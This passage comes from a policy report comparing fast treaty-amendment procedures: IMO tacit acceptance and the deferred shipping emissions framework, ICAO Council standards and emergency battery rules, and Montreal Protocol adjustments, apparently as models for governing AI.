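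The objection has some force because this amendment would have raised very large sums, while MARPOL amendments usually set standards for ships and their equipment, which few parliaments would insist on voting on. LISCR notes that the October draft left two questions to later guidelines: how the IMO would spend the money and who would decide. Under tacit acceptance, governments could have become bound to enforce the charge without a vote in their parliaments and before they knew the fund's rules.

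Supporters answered that the convention allowed the measure. The IMO's legal division had advised that MARPOL could include it if the Parties decided to. The IMO also rejects the word "tax", because the amount would depend on a ship's performance and the money would go to a fund for shipping, not to national treasuries. That distinction doesn't fully resolve the objection, since shipowners would have to pay either way.

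Past practice favored the supporters' choice of procedure. BIMCO describes tacit acceptance as the norm for amending MARPOL and SOLAS for 50 years. It had doubts about the framework and named the economic element as the first part to reconsider, but it considered tacit acceptance essential for any revised version because shipowners need to know when a rule will start to apply. Governments had also used the procedure to add greenhouse gas rules on ship design and carbon intensity in 2011 and 2021, though those rules did not include a charge.

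MARPOL does not resolve the disagreement because it has no test for when an amendment is important enough to need active consent. Governments therefore have to make a political decision each time.

### The vote to adjourn

The session was close to voting on the acceptance procedure on its last day, 17 October, when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. Global Trade Review reports that Singapore jointly led the proposal and that the vote was 57 in favour and 49 against, with 21 abstentions.

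These figures add up to 127, more than the 108 Parties to Annex VI, so the vote must have included states that could not have voted on adoption. The motion also needed only a simple majority. Postponing the decision was therefore much easier than adopting the rules.

The result is only a rough guide to how an adoption vote would have gone, because some governments may have voted to adjourn to allow more time for a compromise. But 49 of the 106 votes cast (46%) were against adjourning, well short of two-thirds, so it seems unlikely that supporters had a secure majority for adoption.

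The adjournment also delayed measures that hardly anyone opposed, because the draft combined them with the framework. One was a zone in the North-East Atlantic with stricter limits on air pollution from ships. The committee adopted it separately in spring 2026, according to *IMO MEPC 84*, a summary by DNV, another classification society.

### A second deferral in December 2026

Governments negotiated for the following year without agreeing on a text. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) reports that nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework when the committee met from 27 April to 1 May 2026. Lloyd's Register (2026) found no possible compromise at that stage between states that wanted to adopt the draft with minimal change and states that favoured a "market readiness" approach. In a submission to the meeting quoted by ENGINE, a marine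 fuel news service, the United States cited the adjournment as evidence of "severe divergence". It remained strongly opposed and backed a proposal from Algeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia and five other states.

The committee planned to resume the extraordinary session on 4 December 2026, if it confirmed the date at its regular session that week. By September the disagreement had spread to the targets. BIMCO (2026) observed that governments might no longer all support the 2023 strategy, which they had adopted unanimously.

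A working group met in the last week of November. Most of the states that spoke still supported the approved design, according to researchers at University College London quoted in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Japan and Singapore led work on a summary of the week's informal talks, but some states objected to formally recognizing even the summary.

On 30 November the IMO extended the regular session through Friday, 4 December, the day it had reserved for the extraordinary session. This ruled out an adoption vote that week, because the IMO had circulated the amendments for adoption at the extraordinary session, not the regular one. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports his argument that forcing a decision could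 make later work on guidelines, certification and verification harder.

World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) gives the supporters' view, blaming "a handful of countries" for holding up a design that most countries supported. Both accounts may be right, because a proposal can have the support of a majority of governments and still fall short of the two-thirds required for adoption.

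### The outline carried forward and the new dates

The December meeting produced a three-page outline, which Dominguez told delegates was "not agreed text". Governments will use it as the basis for new draft amendments to Annex VI. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline makes two main changes. It replaces the two sets of emissions limits with a single set that would later split in two, but leaves the limits and the date of the split undecided. It also includes an option for companies to invest in decarbonization projects instead of paying into the fund. This option is based on an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

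The April 2025 draft can technically still be adopted (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*). But Dominguez made clear that the next negotiations would focus on the new text.

The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions* reports that the committee will meet for one day on 8 April 2027 and again from 11 to 14 October. If it agrees in October, the extraordinary session could resume on 15 October 2027.

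| Step | Plan in April 2025 | Earliest date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | October 2025 | October 2027 |
| Entry into force | 1 March 2027 | 2029 |
| First monitoring or compliance period begins | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2030 |

The new dates appear to be based on tacit acceptance. The April and October meetings are just over six months apart, which leaves enough time to circulate a draft between them. If governments adopted the amendment on 15 October 2027, it could enter into force 16 months later, in mid-February 2029. If it needed 72 active acceptances, no one could predict the year it would enter into force.

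The schedule also depends on a text that governments have not yet written. Tonga warned in December that the outline only postponed the main disputes and that the remaining differences could prove "insurmountable" at the next meeting.

### Was tacit acceptance responsible for the delay?

The tacit procedure starts at adoption, so it never began. No Party had to decide whether to object, and nobody knows whether 36 would have objected. Governments also did not replace the procedure, because they never voted on the American proposal. BIMCO stresses that not taking a decision sets no precedent.

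Opposition to the charge is enough to explain most of what happened. The United States had rejected the framework two months before it raised the acceptance procedure, and the arguments in late 2026 were largely about emissions limits and money. In the meantime, the committee adopted the North-East Atlantic zone under the same convention.

Tacit acceptance probably made the October meeting harder. Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, concludes in its report *Marine environment protection committee* that the challenge to the procedure "crystallised the divide" among delegates. The events of 2025 also fit Bélanger and Morin's reasoning, which implies that reluctant governments will fight harder before adoption if their silence afterwards will bind them, but one case with so much money at stake cannot confirm it.

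The delay before adoption will be at least two years, longer than the 16 months that tacit acceptance would have taken. Any government, including the United States, can also propose explicit acceptance again in October 2027.

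## Civil aviation standards adopted by the ICAO Council

Some proposals for governing AI take as a model the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The 36 governments on its Council adopt technical rules for 193 governments, whereas in shipping every Party to a convention can vote on changes to it. No parliament has to ratify a new rule. Most rules apply about eight months after the vote, but one that the Council approved in March 2026 applied the same day.

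The Chicago Convention lets the Council adopt these standards but also lets any state depart from them, so it is less clear how far they bind a government that dislikes them.

### The four articles behind a standard

The treaty is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention. Four of its articles work together.

Under Article 37, states promise to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. The article also requires ICAO to adopt and amend international standards on subjects such as air traffic control, airworthiness and crew licensing, and on other matters of safety, regularity and efficiency as they arise.

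Article 54(l) gives this work to the Council. It adopts the standards and, "for convenience", designates them as Annexes to the convention.

Under Article 90, the Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, or 24 of its 36 members, and then sends it to every state. The standard becomes effective within three months, or after a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of all states register their disapproval first. In practice the period is longer than three months, because ICAO's policy is to give governments a full three months to respond.

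Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or considers a different rule necessary, must immediately notify ICAO how its own practice differs from the standard. If a standard is amended, the state has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to give this notice or say what it plans to do. The Council then informs all the other states.

So 24 governments can adopt a standard, and 97 would have to disapprove to stop it, a higher threshold than in the shipping conventions. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, disapprovals have never stopped a standard in more than 70 years.

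The 157 states without a seat can join the Council's discussion of a question that especially affects them, but they cannot vote. Their influence comes mainly from the Assembly, where every state has a vote. The Assembly elects the Council every three years and must give adequate representation to the states that matter most in air transport, to others that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and to every major region.

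The Council can add a new Annex by the same two-thirds vote, whereas a new annex to MARPOL needs explicit acceptance. It cannot change the convention itself. Under Article 94, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and ratification by at least two-thirds of the states. According to ICAO (2026), governments signed a protocol on 6 October 2016 to enlarge the Council. It took effect only when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it. *ICAO to elect four additional Council member states in Nov-2026* (2026), from the aviation news service CAPA, reports that ICAO scheduled the election of the four new members for 19 and 20 November 2026, more than ten years after the signing. Once the Council has 40 members, adopting a standard will take 27 votes.

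### From March to November

ICAO uses three dates for each amendment. The adoption date is when the Council votes. The effective date is the deadline for states to disapprove, and the amendment stands unless a majority has done so by then. States should apply the amendment from the applicability date unless they have reported a difference. The effective date is closest to entry into force in other treaties, but the applicability date matters more to airlines and airports.

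ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume V* (2025), a letter to governments about radio frequencies for aviation, gives a typical timetable.

| Step | Date | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The Council adopts the amendment | 28 March 2025 | – |
| ICAO writes to all states | 14 April 2025 | 17 days |
| Disapproval deadline and effective date | 4 August 2025 | About 4 months |
| Deadline for reporting differences | 27 October 2025 | 7 months |
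| Applicability date | 27 November 2025 | 8 months |

In the letter, ICAO tells governments that if they do not reply, it will take this to mean that they do not disapprove. It also gives them much longer to report differences than the 60 days in Article 38 of the convention, which would have run out on 27 May.

The dates in 2026 were almost the same. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 63 to Annex 4* (2026) gives 3 August as the effective date and 26 November as the applicability date for a change to the rules on aeronautical charts.

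The eight months from adoption to application are half the minimum wait under MARPOL, but they do not include drafting. ICAO estimates that a proposal typically takes about two years to reach adoption, during which expert panels develop it, governments comment, and the Air Navigation Commission, a body of technical experts that advises the Council, reviews it. An ordinary standard therefore takes about 32 months from first proposal to application, and the fast procedure in Article 90 covers only the last quarter.

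Some standards take much longer to apply. ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025) lists 13 amendments. Parts of several would not apply until November 2026, and new rules on obstacles around airports not until 21 November 2030.

ICAO's own policies also slow the Council down. *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a paper the Council presented to the 2013 Assembly, includes a policy that no Annex should change more than once in a calendar year. Another calls for "a high degree of stability" so that national regulations can stay stable too. Governments adopted the four-year cycle for SOLAS amendments probably for similar reasons.

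### Do the standards bind without ratification?

An ICAO standard, once effective, binds a state except where the state has reported a difference. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision establishing the position to be taken* (2022) describes effective standards as binding on all ICAO states, but only within the limits of the convention, particularly Articles 37 and 38. The ICAO letter of 2025 uses the phrase "conditional binding force".

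Those limits leave governments a lot of room. A state can decide without the Council's approval that compliance is impracticable or a different rule is necessary. It can depart from a single paragraph and accept the rest. It can also report a new difference years later, while a Party to SOLAS has to object before the amendment counts as accepted. The duty to report covers only standards, and the Annexes also contain recommended practices, which states "endeavour" to follow.

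Many of the differences that governments report are not refusals to follow a standard. ICAO asks governments to sort them into three categories: national rules that are stricter than the standard, rules that work in a different way, and rules that are less protective or not yet in place.

Ratification is therefore unnecessary, but a state keeps its right of consent, as it does under tacit acceptance in shipping, provided that it reports a difference. A government that formally disapproved of an amendment must still report its difference separately if the amendment becomes effective.

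Over the high seas, states cannot choose to depart from ICAO's rules of the air. Article 12 provides that the rules in force there "shall be those established under this Convention", with no exception for national differences. Within its own airspace, a state only has to keep its rules uniform with ICAO's "to the greatest possible extent". The Council therefore comes closest to legislating over the high seas, where no state has airspace of its own. But the convention covers only civil aircraft, so military, customs and police aircraft are exempt.

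A binding standard may also take years to reach most aircraft. Under Article 41, a new airworthiness standard does not apply to an aircraft type if the manufacturer submits the prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. SOLAS protects existing ships in a similar way.

### Licences, audits and access to foreign airspace

A state may legally report a difference, but doing so can make it harder for its airlines to fly abroad. Article 33 requires states to recognize each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft or pilot falls short of a standard, Article 39 requires a note of the shortfall on the certificate or licence. Article 40 bars that aircraft or pilot from international flights unless each country they enter gives permission.

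Article 6 also requires scheduled airlines to get permission from every country they serve. The European Union has a common system for refusing permission, under a 2005 regulation that sets up a list of airlines banned from operating there.

This pressure is similar to that created by the certificate rule in SOLAS. It is probably uneven, because a small country whose airline depends on a few foreign airports has more to lose from a reported shortfall than a country whose own airports every airline wants to use.

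The convention also provides for formal penalties. If the Council finds that an airline is ignoring a final decision in a dispute, all states must close their airspace to that airline. The Assembly must suspend the voting rights of a state in default.

Other governments can react to a difference only if they know about it, and reporting has been poor. In a 2013 paper based on its audits of states' aviation safety oversight, ICAO called the reporting and publication of differences "far from satisfactory". Most of the states that failed in this duty had no effective procedure for identifying differences, and 52% of all the audited states had no formal training programme for the staff involved. ICAO was also slow to publish the differences that states had reported. In some cases it took an average of 22 months after an amendment became applicable, and the longest delay was 45 months.

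These figures are old and exclude differences that states never reported. ICAO now has an electronic filing system, but the guidance attached to its 2025 letter still describes the timeliness of notifications as "not entirely satisfactory". According to *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025), a notice from the European Civil Aviation Conference, officials from 15 European states attended a workshop in July 2025 on filing differences and keeping the evidence that auditors ask for. This suggests that the task is difficult even for experienced administrations.

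The 2013 paper identifies the number of amendments as one cause. Governments found it hard to keep up with so many new standards in a short time, especially when a standard required money or changes by industry. ICAO cannot tell whether a silent government has complied or has not read the letter, and other states may assume compliance in either case. Any procedure that relies on silence has this weakness.

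### The 2016 ban on lithium-ion battery cargo

The Council can act much faster when it does not have to amend an Annex. Annex 18 contains the general rules on dangerous goods, and the details are in a separate document, the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods by Air. Each edition covers two years, and the Council can change the current one by approving an addendum. An addendum can take effect sooner than an amendment to an Annex because the waiting period in Article 90 covers only Annexes and their amendments.

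The Council used this route in 2016 for lithium-ion batteries. *Hazardous Materials* (2019), a rule issued by the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), explains the danger. An overheated cell gives off heat and flammable gas, which can set off the cells next to it. Tests by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) showed that the gas from about six fully charged cells, once ignited, could raise the pressure in a cargo compartment beyond what it can withstand. The fire-suppression gas on passenger aircraft put out open flames but did not stop the reaction from spreading. Investigators suspected battery cargo of causing or worsening fires in 2007, 2010 and 2011 that destroyed three aircraft and killed four people.

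Experts from aviation and the battery industry met three times in 2014 and 2015 to work on the problem. In July 2015, two major aircraft manufacturers told airlines that they supported a ban on dense shipments of these batteries on passenger aircraft until safer methods were available.

ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel nevertheless voted 11 to 7 against a ban on 28 October 2015. Cargo Facts' *ICAO panel rejects lithium battery ban* lists the votes. The United States, Russia, Brazil, China and Spain voted for the ban, along with representatives of pilots and aircraft manufacturers. Ten states, including France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the airlines' association voted against it. The panel could only make a recommendation, but Claims Journal's *UN Panel Rejects Rechargable Battery Ban on Air Shipments Despite Fire Risk* (2015) reported that it would be unusual for ICAO not to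 follow it.

Three months later, ICAO did not follow it. The Air Navigation Commission recommended a ban on 27 January 2016, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *ICAO Bans Bulk Shipments of Lithium Batteries as Cargo on Passenger Aircraft* (2016). The rechargeable battery industry's association called this "an unprecedented departure from ICAO's procedures" in a statement quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. ICAO (2016) announced on 22 February that the Council had adopted the ban, which would take effect 39 days later, on 1 April.

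The Council approved three measures:

- Airlines could no longer carry lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft.
- Shippers had to limit the charge of lithium-ion batteries on cargo aircraft to 30% of capacity.
- Shippers could use the simplified rules for small batteries for only one package per consignment.

The measures did not cover batteries that passengers carried. The ban and the charge limit also did not apply to batteries packed with or installed in equipment. ICAO's *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2016), a bulletin of 16 March, gave governments details of the measures about two weeks before they took effect. The bulletin also reported concerns that more shippers might mislabel their batteries or fail to declare them.

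Although the United States had voted for the ban, PHMSA did not put the measures into American regulations until 6 March 2019, almost three years after they took effect internationally. Congress had set a deadline in a 2018 law, and to meet it the agency issued an interim rule without the usual public comment period. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2022) replaced that rule with a final one in December 2022. ICAO had described the ban as temporary and expected a packaging standard by 2018 that might allow it to end.

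The American delay probably did little harm, because PHMSA found evidence that companies were already following the ICAO rule before US law required them to. PHMSA therefore expected the domestic ban to add little or no safety on passenger aircraft.

The 39 days also cover only the last stage of the process. Experts had been meeting since 2014, and governments argued over the ban itself in the three months between the panel's vote and the Commission's recommendation.

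### A rule that applied on the day of the decision

The Council used an addendum again in 2026, this time for power banks. A fire had destroyed an aircraft in January 2025, and according to ICAO's *Information Related to Addendum No. 1 to the 2025-2026 Edition*, the likely cause was a short circuit in a lithium-ion battery in an overhead compartment. The ICAO Assembly discussed the risk that autumn, and the Dangerous Goods Panel analysed it from 6 to 10 October. ICAO's *New power bank restrictions will safeguard international aviation* reports that the Air Navigation Commission endorsed the panel's proposals with some revisions.

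The Council approved the addendum on 27 March 2026, and it applied from that day. Each person may carry no more than two power banks and may not recharge them on board, except for those that crew members need for their work. ICAO's bulletin explaining the change to governments, *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2026), is dated 7 April, 11 days after the rule began to apply. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Changes to rules on the carriage of lithium cells/batteries and power banks* (2026) also gives 27 March as the effective date.

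| | Radio frequency amendment | Battery cargo ban | Power bank limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document changed | Annex 10 | Technical Instructions | Technical Instructions |
| Council decision | 28 March 2025 | 22 February 2016 | 27 March 2026 |
| Applicable | 27 November 2025 | 1 April 2016 | 27 March 2026 |
| Wait after the decision | 244 days | 39 days | None |

The process still took 14 months from the fire, including more than five months between the panel's meeting and the Council's decision. Reuters' *UN aviation agency limits use of power banks to two per passenger* reports that South Korea and airlines such as the Lufthansa Group had introduced restrictions before the Council's decision.

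ICAO seems to have made no similar emergency change in 2025. The power bank rule was the first addendum to an edition that covers both years, and none of the 13 Annex amendments that became effective in 2025 applied before 27 November.

Both emergency rules were simple to carry out because airlines did not need new equipment. They only had to refuse a type of cargo or tell passengers to bring no more than two power banks. A same-day start would not have worked for a standard that required manufacturers to redesign aircraft.

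### How late papers cause trouble for the European Union

A council that acts quickly is a problem for members that need time to decide how to vote. All EU member states belong to ICAO, while the EU is only an observer. But EU law covers much of aviation safety, so the member states need a common position before ICAO adopts standards on those subjects. Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires national ministers to adopt that position as a formal decision.

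ICAO's internal rules allow some papers to arrive ten days before a Council session and others only 24 hours before. The European Commission warned in October 2022 that this could leave too little time to prepare and adopt the decision that EU law requires. The Commission must study the papers and draft a position before the governments can agree on one.

Until then, the EU had dealt with standards session by session. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (January 2022), the European Commission asked ministers for a full decision on ten amendments that ICAO expected to adopt at one session or soon afterwards.

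The Commission proposed that ministers approve general principles for several years at a time. Before each ICAO session, it would send governments a detailed position, which they could approve without a new formal decision. The EU adopted this arrangement on 28 March 2023 and extended it in December 2025.

The Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) is dated 6 March 2026, and the ICAO Council was due to start voting on 23 March at the earliest. The document supports adopting several amendments for which ICAO's working paper was "not yet available" at the time of drafting. It also commits EU states not to register disapproval after adoption, provided that the ICAO Council makes no substantial changes.

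The EU governments knew something about the proposals when they voted, because ICAO had consulted states on earlier drafts. Their representatives could also still adjust the position in meetings during the session. But the EU keeps pace with ICAO partly by settling its position before it has the final papers, which leaves less room for scrutiny. Where it still uses the full procedure, the timing is tight. The Council of the European Union (2026) adopted a separate decision on one further amendment on 17 March, six days before the session opened.

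The battery dispute shows why a common position matters. In the panel's 2015 vote, Spain supported the ban, while France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands opposed it.

Other members may have trouble with the pace. The agenda for the March 2026 session included an item called "SARPs Applicability Dates Challenges" (SARPs are ICAO's standards and recommended practices).

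## Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can tighten the controls on a chemical it already lists by adopting an adjustment. An adjustment binds every Party without ratification, including any that opposed it. By contrast, a government that dislikes a new ICAO standard can report a difference and keep its own rule.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. At first it covered eight substances: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used as refrigerants and aerosol propellants, and three halons, used to put out fires. According to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, a list from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the Parties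 adopted adjustments at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018.

### Article 2(9), clause by clause

Clause (a) lets the Parties adjust the limits on production and consumption and the dates when those limits apply. They can also adjust the numbers that weight one chemical against another, such as the ozone depletion potential, which compares a chemical's effect on ozone with that of the same mass of CFC-11. They must base their decision on the assessments that Article 6 requires, in which expert panels review the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals.

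Under clause (b), the protocol's secretariat must send a proposal to all Parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The shipping conventions require the same notice.

Under clause (c), the Parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt an adjustment as a last resort by a two-thirds vote of the Parties present and voting. The votes in favour must include a majority of the developing countries that qualify for easier terms under Article 5 and a majority of all the other Parties. If 110 developing and 40 developed countries voted, for example, an adjustment would need 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed countries. Twenty developed countries could therefore block it, whereas blocking it under the two-thirds rule alone would take 51 countries.

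Under the original rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the Parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, so the heaviest users could block an adjustment, much as states with large fleets can in shipping. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* contains the change to the present rule. The Parties had to use an ordinary amendment because the voting rule is part of the protocol's main text, which they could not adjust. The amendment entered into force on 10 August 1992.

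Governments appear never to have voted on an adjustment. The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) and its 1997 notice of the same title record adoption and mention no vote. The Parties also avoided a vote when they disagreed on a related question, the exemptions for the soil pesticide methyl bromide. They deadlocked in November 2003, called an extraordinary meeting and reached agreement there in March 2004, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The voting rule probably still helps produce consensus, because a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

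Clause (d) makes the decisions "binding on all Parties". The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, must notify the Parties "forthwith", and the adjustment enters into force six months after that notice unless the decision provides otherwise. In 1995 the Parties used this exception to delay lowering methyl bromide's ozone depletion potential from 0.7 to 0.6 until 1 January 1997, almost 13 months after adoption. The clause sets no minimum period, so they could in principle also choose one shorter than six months.

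Article 2(9) has no objection period and no opt-out. A Party that cannot accept an adjustment must persuade the others before adoption or withdraw from the protocol. Bélanger and Morin found no case in which governments had used a procedure of this kind to impose substantial duties by amendment, but adjustments have imposed such duties several times. Their count may omit adjustments because the protocol keeps them separate from amendments.

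### Adjustments and amendments from the same meetings

At each of four meetings, the Parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment, so the two procedures can be compared directly. The same governments negotiated both texts in the same week, but only the amendment needed ratification.

| Meeting and date of adoption | Adjustments in force | Months | Amendment in force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
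| London, 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 | 10 August 1992 | 25 |
| Copenhagen, 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 10 | 14 June 1994 | 19 |
| Vienna, 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 8 | No amendment | – |
| Montreal, 17 September 1997 | 5 June 1998 | 9 | 10 November 1999 | 26 |
| Beijing, 3 December 1999 | 28 July 2000 | 8 | 25 February 2002 | 27 |
| Montreal, September 2007 | 14 May 2008 | 8 | No amendment | – |
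| Kigali, 15 October 2016 | No adjustments | – | 1 January 2019 | 27 |

For the four meetings that produced both adjustments and amendments, the adjustments took just under nine months on average to enter into force, while the amendments took 24 months.

Comparing the dates of entry into force understates the difference, because an adjustment binds every Party on that date, while an amendment binds only the Parties that have ratified it. An amendment also needs few ratifications to enter into force. The United Nations notice of 5 December 1997 announced that the adjustments would enter into force six months later. The amendment from the same meeting would enter into force on 1 January 1999 if 20 Parties had ratified it by then, or otherwise 90 days after the twentieth ratification. It entered into force ten months after the January date.

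Most Parties took longer still. A United Nations handbook records 65 ratifications of the London Amendment by 31 July 1993, three years after its adoption. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that Afghanistan joined the amendment in 2004 and Angola in 2011. The adjustments from the same London meeting had bound all Parties since March 1991.

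Adjustments took eight to ten months to take effect, partly because the six-month waiting period starts only when the depositary sends notice. The depositary did so 60 days after adoption in 1995, 79 days after in 1997 and about 54 days after in 2007. A treaty that counted the six months from adoption would save about two months, and governments that learned of the decision at the meeting would still have six months to prepare.

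Some of these changes were large. In 1995 the Parties agreed that developed countries would end most production and consumption of methyl bromide by 2010, and in 1997 they moved the date to 2005. Developing countries had faced only a freeze from 2002. The 1997 adjustment required them to cut their use by 20% by 2005 and end it by 2015, apart from agreed critical uses.

### The faster phase-out of HCFCs

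The 2007 adjustment concerned hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone than CFCs. Industry had adopted them as temporary replacements, mainly in refrigeration and air conditioning. *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009), a rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency, traces the decision from the scientific findings to the new limits.

The protocol's science panel presented its latest assessment to the Parties in October 2006. The panel projected that ozone-depleting chlorine over the middle latitudes would return to its pre-1980 level in 2049, five years later than the previous assessment had estimated. Its scenarios also showed that cutting HCFCs could do more for recovery than cutting any other group of compounds. The United States submitted a proposal in March 2007, one of six that the Parties considered. A working group met in Nairobi in June, and the Parties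 adopted the adjustment in September. The depositary notified the Parties on 14 November, and the new schedule became binding on 14 May 2008.

The process therefore took about 14 months from the American proposal and 19 months from the scientific findings. Under the shipping conventions, an amendment takes at least 22 to 24 months from circulation to entry into force.

Developed countries had already agreed to cut HCFCs by 65% by 2010, and the adjustment raised this to 75%. Their later consumption targets stayed the same, but production now had to follow a matching schedule. Under the 1995 rules, developing countries would have frozen their consumption in 2016 at its 2015 level and ended it in 2040, with no steps in between. The adjustment required them to freeze both production and consumption in 2013 and cut them by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 and 97.5% by 2030. They could use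 a small amount to service existing equipment until 2040.

The first of the earlier targets took effect on 1 January 2010, more than 19 months after the adjustment entered into force, so companies still had time to prepare. The quick procedure mattered mostly because it made the future dates certain. From May 2008, a manufacturer could plan around the 2010 limit without waiting to see which countries would ratify it.

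### New substances still need an amendment

An adjustment can change the controls only on substances that the protocol already lists. To add a new substance, the Parties must amend the protocol under Article 2(10). Elizabeth DeSombre explains in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol* that two-thirds of the Parties can adopt an amendment by vote, but each state then decides whether to ratify it.

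Amendments and adjustments often work in sequence. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 brought HCFCs and methyl bromide under control, and the Parties later tightened the limits by adjustment. Under the protocol, adjustments bind "all Parties", but an adjustment to limits introduced by an amendment presumably does not bind a Party that never ratified that amendment, since that Party has no such limits to adjust.

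The 2007 adjustment shows a limit of the faster procedure, which applies only to substances the protocol already lists. When EPA explained why the United States could give up HCFCs sooner, it cited hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry was already using in new air conditioners and refrigerators. HFCs do little harm to ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments wanted to limit them too, but needed an amendment to do so because the protocol did not list them.

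The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment in Rwanda on 15 October 2016. According to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016), the amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, except for its changes to the article on trade with states outside the protocol.

States were still ratifying the Kigali Amendment almost seven years after it entered into force. The Dutch Treaty Database lists nine ratifications between August and December 2025, including Saudi Arabia on 10 September, Pakistan on 22 October and Malta on 19 December. The amendment took effect for Malta on 19 March 2026, nearly nine and a half years after adoption. UNEP's *Decisions* shows that nearly every meeting of the Parties since the early 1990s has adopted a decision on ratification, most recently on the Kigali Amendment, but these reminders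 don't seem to have made ratification fast.

HFCs are now in Annex F of the protocol, so the Parties can tighten the limits on them by adjustment. The Parties need the slower process of amendment and ratification only once for each group of chemicals. If drafters can describe a broad category at the start, later governments will need fewer amendments, but the states joining the treaty must accept future controls on things that may not yet exist.

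### Why governments consented in advance

By joining the protocol, a government agrees to obligations whose content it does not yet know. Several features made this easier to accept.

The Parties must base any adjustment on the scientific assessments. The panels that write them serve all Parties, so a government facing a stricter limit could examine the same evidence as those proposing it. EPA believed that the 2006 findings helped persuade many governments, including the US government, to consider a faster phase-out of HCFCs. However, the assessments could not determine who should bear the cost.

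Funding and extra time helped with that problem. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund and required the Parties' financial mechanism to cover "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance for qualifying developing countries. These countries could also delay both the original and the new controls by ten years. A country that could not comply because funding or technology had not arrived could notify the secretariat. The Parties then had to consider the case at their next meeting, and in the meantime could not start non-compliance proceedings against the country. This protected poorer countries against duties they could not afford, but it was not an opt-out, because the obligation remained.

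The 1990 voting rule gave the same countries political protection. They used few of the chemicals, so they would have had little influence under the old rule, which was based on consumption.

Companies also had alternatives by the time the Parties set many of the stricter limits. DeSombre writes that no substitute was readily apparent at first and that companies resisted restrictions on an important class of chemicals. By 2009 EPA had reviewed about 400 alternatives to ozone-depleting substances and found at least one suitable option for every use of the HCFCs covered by its new rule, although three niche uses needed more time. A faster phase-out partly confirmed a change that companies had already begun. HCFC-22 made up half of the refrigerant in existing food stores, but only about 5% of the new food-store refrigeration systems installed that year used it.

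The protocol's trade rules penalized states that stayed outside it. Parties had to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons from non-Parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Under the London Amendment, a state that had joined the protocol but not accepted the controls on a particular substance counted as a non-Party for trade in that substance. A state that withdrew to escape an adjustment would therefore lose trade with Parties in controlled substances, unless it could show that it met the controls anyway.

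The features worked together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. DeSombre warns against treating the ozone case as typical, because the chemicals were specific and man-made, their uses were fairly limited, and the scientific uncertainty was easier to resolve than in many other environmental disputes. She also describes a black market in CFCs, which was partly a side effect of how governments chose to implement the treaty. Customs officers may still have to deal with smuggling even when an adjustment binds every Party.

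### How an adjustment reaches American law

The United States ratified the protocol in 1988, and Congress wrote it into domestic law in 1990. The Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2015), defines the protocol to include "adjustments adopted by Parties thereto" and amendments in force. If the Parties speed up a phase-out, EPA must, after public notice and comment, issue regulations with a stricter schedule. Where the act and the protocol conflict, the stricter provision applies.

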